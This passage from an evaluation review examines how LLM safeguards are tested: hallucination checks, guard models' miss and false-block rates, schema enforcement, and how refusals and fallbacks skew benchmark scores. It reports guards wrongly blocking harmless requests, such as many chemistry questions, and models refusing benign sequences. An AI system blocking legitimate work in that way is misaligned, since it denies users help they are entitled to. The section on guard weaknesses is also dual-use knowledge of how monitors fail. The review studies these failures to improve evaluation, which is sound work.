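Rewriting requires extra model calls, and Mulakkayala and colleagues had no control that used the same computation in another way. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) has a closer control, a baseline that also gets a chance to correct the answer but without a list of suspected errors. This separates the value of the list from the value of a second attempt, but the baseline still uses less computation because it doesn't search for errors. *PAG* compared self-correction with sampling new answers at a stated amount of computation, but on maths problems.

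### Zeros that the design guarantees

The test of Grid-Mind, the assistant for power-grid engineers, detected no invented numbers with or without its checks. Shamseldein built the checks after a model gave about 127 megawatts as the amount one point on a test grid could take, when the verified limit was 3.9. One check sends capacity questions straight to a simulator. Another scans replies for fixed patterns, such as a number followed by "MW", and adds a warning if the model didn't use a suitable tool.

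In the ablation, both models used the simulator for every capacity question even with the checks off, so the original failure could not recur. The scanner, as described, ignores any reply that follows a suitable tool call. If a model ran the simulator, got 3.9 and wrote 39, the scanner would not flag the error. It could also miss a number phrased in an unexpected way. Answers did come faster with the checks on, and one model's average time fell from 94 to 28 seconds.

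*Grounded Optimization* (2026), which tests a system for rewriting personal documents, reports that its full set of defences cut detected hallucinations by 95% to 99%. It also warns that the zeros in one category, contamination, are "structurally guaranteed", because the detector for that category is tied to the defence. Leaving that category out changes the results considerably:

| Model | All detected errors | Reduction | Errors without contamination | Reduction |
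|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 62 to 3 | 95% | 7 to 3 | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 134 to 1 | 99% | 28 to 1 | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 111 to 3 | 97% | 23 to 3 | 87% |

The defences still seem to help, but the counts for GPT-4.1 nano are too small to show much, and its fabrications rose from zero to two.

### Guards against harmful output

A guard is a validator that looks for harmful content, and many guards are language models. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a guard's verdict on a reply changes when the guard also sees documents retrieved for the user's request. The verdict shouldn't change, because the reply is the same and the documents were harmless Wikipedia passages. The team collected about 54,000 replies from eight models to harmful requests, and had five guards judge each reply with and without the documents.

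The verdict changed in 8.4% of cases on average, ranging from 5% to 15% depending on the guard. Of 150 changes labelled by hand, 64% replaced a right verdict with a wrong one. If that share is typical, the documents made about 5.4% of verdicts wrong and corrected about 3.0%. A single document caused most of the changes. Asking the guards to reason harder or to take the context into account helped only slightly.

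The study measures consistency, so it doesn't show how much harm the guards prevent. But it suggests that a guard's score on replies alone may not apply when its input includes everything the product passes to it, so the broker should test the guard with the letters included.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports missed violations, false blocks and delay for a guard that checks both requests and replies for customer-facing AI agents at Uber. The guard uses a list of what each agent is supposed to do. On a benchmark of about 2,200 messages, it let through 4.7% of bad messages, compared with 25.0% for the same kind of model given only a general description of the agent. Both blocked about 3.7% of legitimate messages.

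Much of that gain came from messages outside the agent's job but not necessarily harmful. Detection of these rose from 57% to 94%, while detection of attacks rose from 93% to at least 97%. The benchmark's labels come from the same list the guard uses, so an omission in the list would affect both. The team revised the list after studying the guard's mistakes on the benchmark, although it also reports a check on held-out data.

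Uber wanted each check to take less than 100 milliseconds. In a separate comparison, the model it chose had a median delay of 95 milliseconds and let through 15% of a set of generic attacks. A slower model, at 150 milliseconds, let through 7% but blocked slightly more legitimate requests.

False blocks can also be concentrated in one subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the predecessor of the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Anthropic's earlier guard wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from one general chemistry test and 26% from a harder one. A guard can therefore have a low false-block rate across all traffic and still often block harmless chemistry questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, but they need more computation.

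Averaging a guard's accuracy on harmful and harmless requests can hide how often it wrongly flags harmless ones. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested guards that check the user's request. Llama Guard 3 recognised 96% of harmful requests but only 57% of harmless ones, an average of 77%. WildGuard recognised 89% and 92%, an average of 90%. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, Llama Guard 3 would wrongly flag about 429 of the other 999 and WildGuard about 83, assuming that ordinary requests were as difficult as those in the test. The paper's own system adds advice to the request instead of blocking it, and increases response time by 2% to 10%.

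A count of blocks alone is even harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that the new safeguards can inconvenience harmless users. The increase doesn't mean that harm fell tenfold, because a guard that flagged more requests at random would also block more.

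### Retrying or constraining the format

A developer can enforce a format by checking the output and asking the model to retry if it is invalid, or by constraining what the model can write. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested retrying on nine models. Each run had three steps, each with a schema, and a failed step could be retried up to three times. Only 75.7% of first attempts were valid, but 948 of 973 runs eventually finished.

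Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 24 of the 25 failures. It put every first reply in a code fence, which the validator rejected with only a JSON parsing error. In more than half of its fenced replies, the record inside broke another rule, usually a length limit. In all 24 failed runs, a field that was too long in the first reply was still too long in the last. Removing the fence before checking would have revealed the length error sooner, though Verma didn't test whether the model would then have fixed it. Verma also didn't score the values.

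Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested the second approach and did score content. Five small models complied with the schema on 79% to 100% of tasks without constrained decoding, and on 100% with it. There were only 14 tasks, so 79% means three failures. Constrained decoding also corrected some values, for example by making a model write a price as a number instead of text. But one model still left out an email that the task required and the schema didn't, and another got full marks for an email whose body was just "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

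Singh and colleagues compared ordinary prompting with an enforced schema on 115 items from their meeting recordings. The last column divides value accuracy by the pass rate:

| Model | Records that passed the schema | Value accuracy | Accuracy among passing records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% to 95.6% | 23.7% to 27.0% | 27.6% to 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.3% to 86.9% | 19.0% to 21.2% | 24.6% to 24.4% |
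| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% to 80.8% | 18.0% to 17.3% | 20.7% to 21.4% |

Enforcement changed how many records passed, for the worse with GPT-5.4, but had almost no effect on whether their values were right.

Matveev (2026), in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, comes closest to a direct comparison of the two approaches. The study ran 21 models on four tasks, with and without constrained decoding, and allowed up to three repairs in each case. Averaged over the tasks, first-attempt accuracy was about 71% without constraints and 70% with them. After repairs it was about 78% and 82%, and the constrained version used 29% fewer tokens. (These averages contradict the paper's own summary, which gives plain JSON the best final accuracy.)

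The final figures don't show what retries would achieve in practice, because the test triggered a repair whenever the output differed from the correct answer, which a real validator doesn't have. The constrained setting also used a general JSON mode, which doesn't normally enforce a particular schema. A better test would use a validator that sees only the schema and the source, and would compare retries, an enforced schema and both together on the same requests.

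Neither approach covers every rule. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that providers' constrained modes rejected some schemas and that extraction accuracy sometimes fell. No output was valid under a 369-field schema for company filings. *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026), a study of generated electronic circuits, found that constrained decoding would have prevented only three schema failures, or 2.0% of one model's circuits. Constrained decoding can't prevent faults such as an unconnected component, because they depend on how the whole circuit fits together.

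### When a safeguard blocks an outside test

Safeguards can also make it difficult for outsiders to measure a model. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests to Claude Fable 5 went automatically to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Developers who used the model through their own software got a refusal unless they turned on the same fallback. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this affected roughly 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis included Opus 4.8's answers in Fable 5's score, which ranked first.

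Counting refusals as failures, instead of using the fallback answers, barely changed Vals AI's overall score for Fable 5, which fell from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the model's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank dropped from second to 94th.

Both scores are correct, but the first measures what a customer gets with the fallback on, and the second measures what a customer gets with it off. Testers could also score only the tasks that Fable 5 answered itself, which gives more information about the model but leaves out whatever its classifiers flagged. Testers should publish the number of refusals and fallbacks so that readers can calculate the score they need.

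How refusals are counted also affects tests of models as safety checkers. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave models biological sequences to screen, and some refused. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxin sequences and 38% of the harmless ones. The true positive rate can differ by a factor of ten depending on whether refusals are left out or counted as detections. Neither method is quite right. Counting refusals as detections assumes that the model recognised a toxin, which isn't necessarily true, while leaving them out ignores the fact that refusals are more common when there is one.

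### Which results meet a sound design

| Test | Is the grader independent of the validator? | Does it measure the loss of correct output? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehman and Yeh, filtering claims | Partly | Partly | Few questions, graded by the same model family |
| Mulakkayala and colleagues, repairing claims | Two of three judges | Only text kept and clean answers edited | Judges flag most clean answers |
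| Shamseldein, checking numbers | No | No | The error never occurred |
| Pal and colleagues, guarding an agent | No | Yes | The guard and the labels share one list |
| Singh and colleagues, enforcing a schema | Yes | Yes, through value accuracy | 115 items from one kind of source |
| Matveev, retries and constraints | Yes | Yes, through accuracy | Retries depend on the correct answer |

None of these tests meets the full protocol. The schema test comes closest, because it changes only the enforcement and scores the values against independent reference answers. It supports only the conclusion that enforcement did little to improve the accuracy of the values for these models and recordings. The repair study is good evidence that deletion removes more unsupported material than rewriting and also loses more text, but it is not good evidence of the size of either effect. Grid-Mind's ablation provides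 no evidence that its checks reduce invented numbers.

The tests of guards measure how well the guards classify messages, not how much harm reaches users. Measuring that harm would require a randomized comparison on live traffic with independent graders, like Korom and colleagues' trial of warnings for clinicians in Nairobi.
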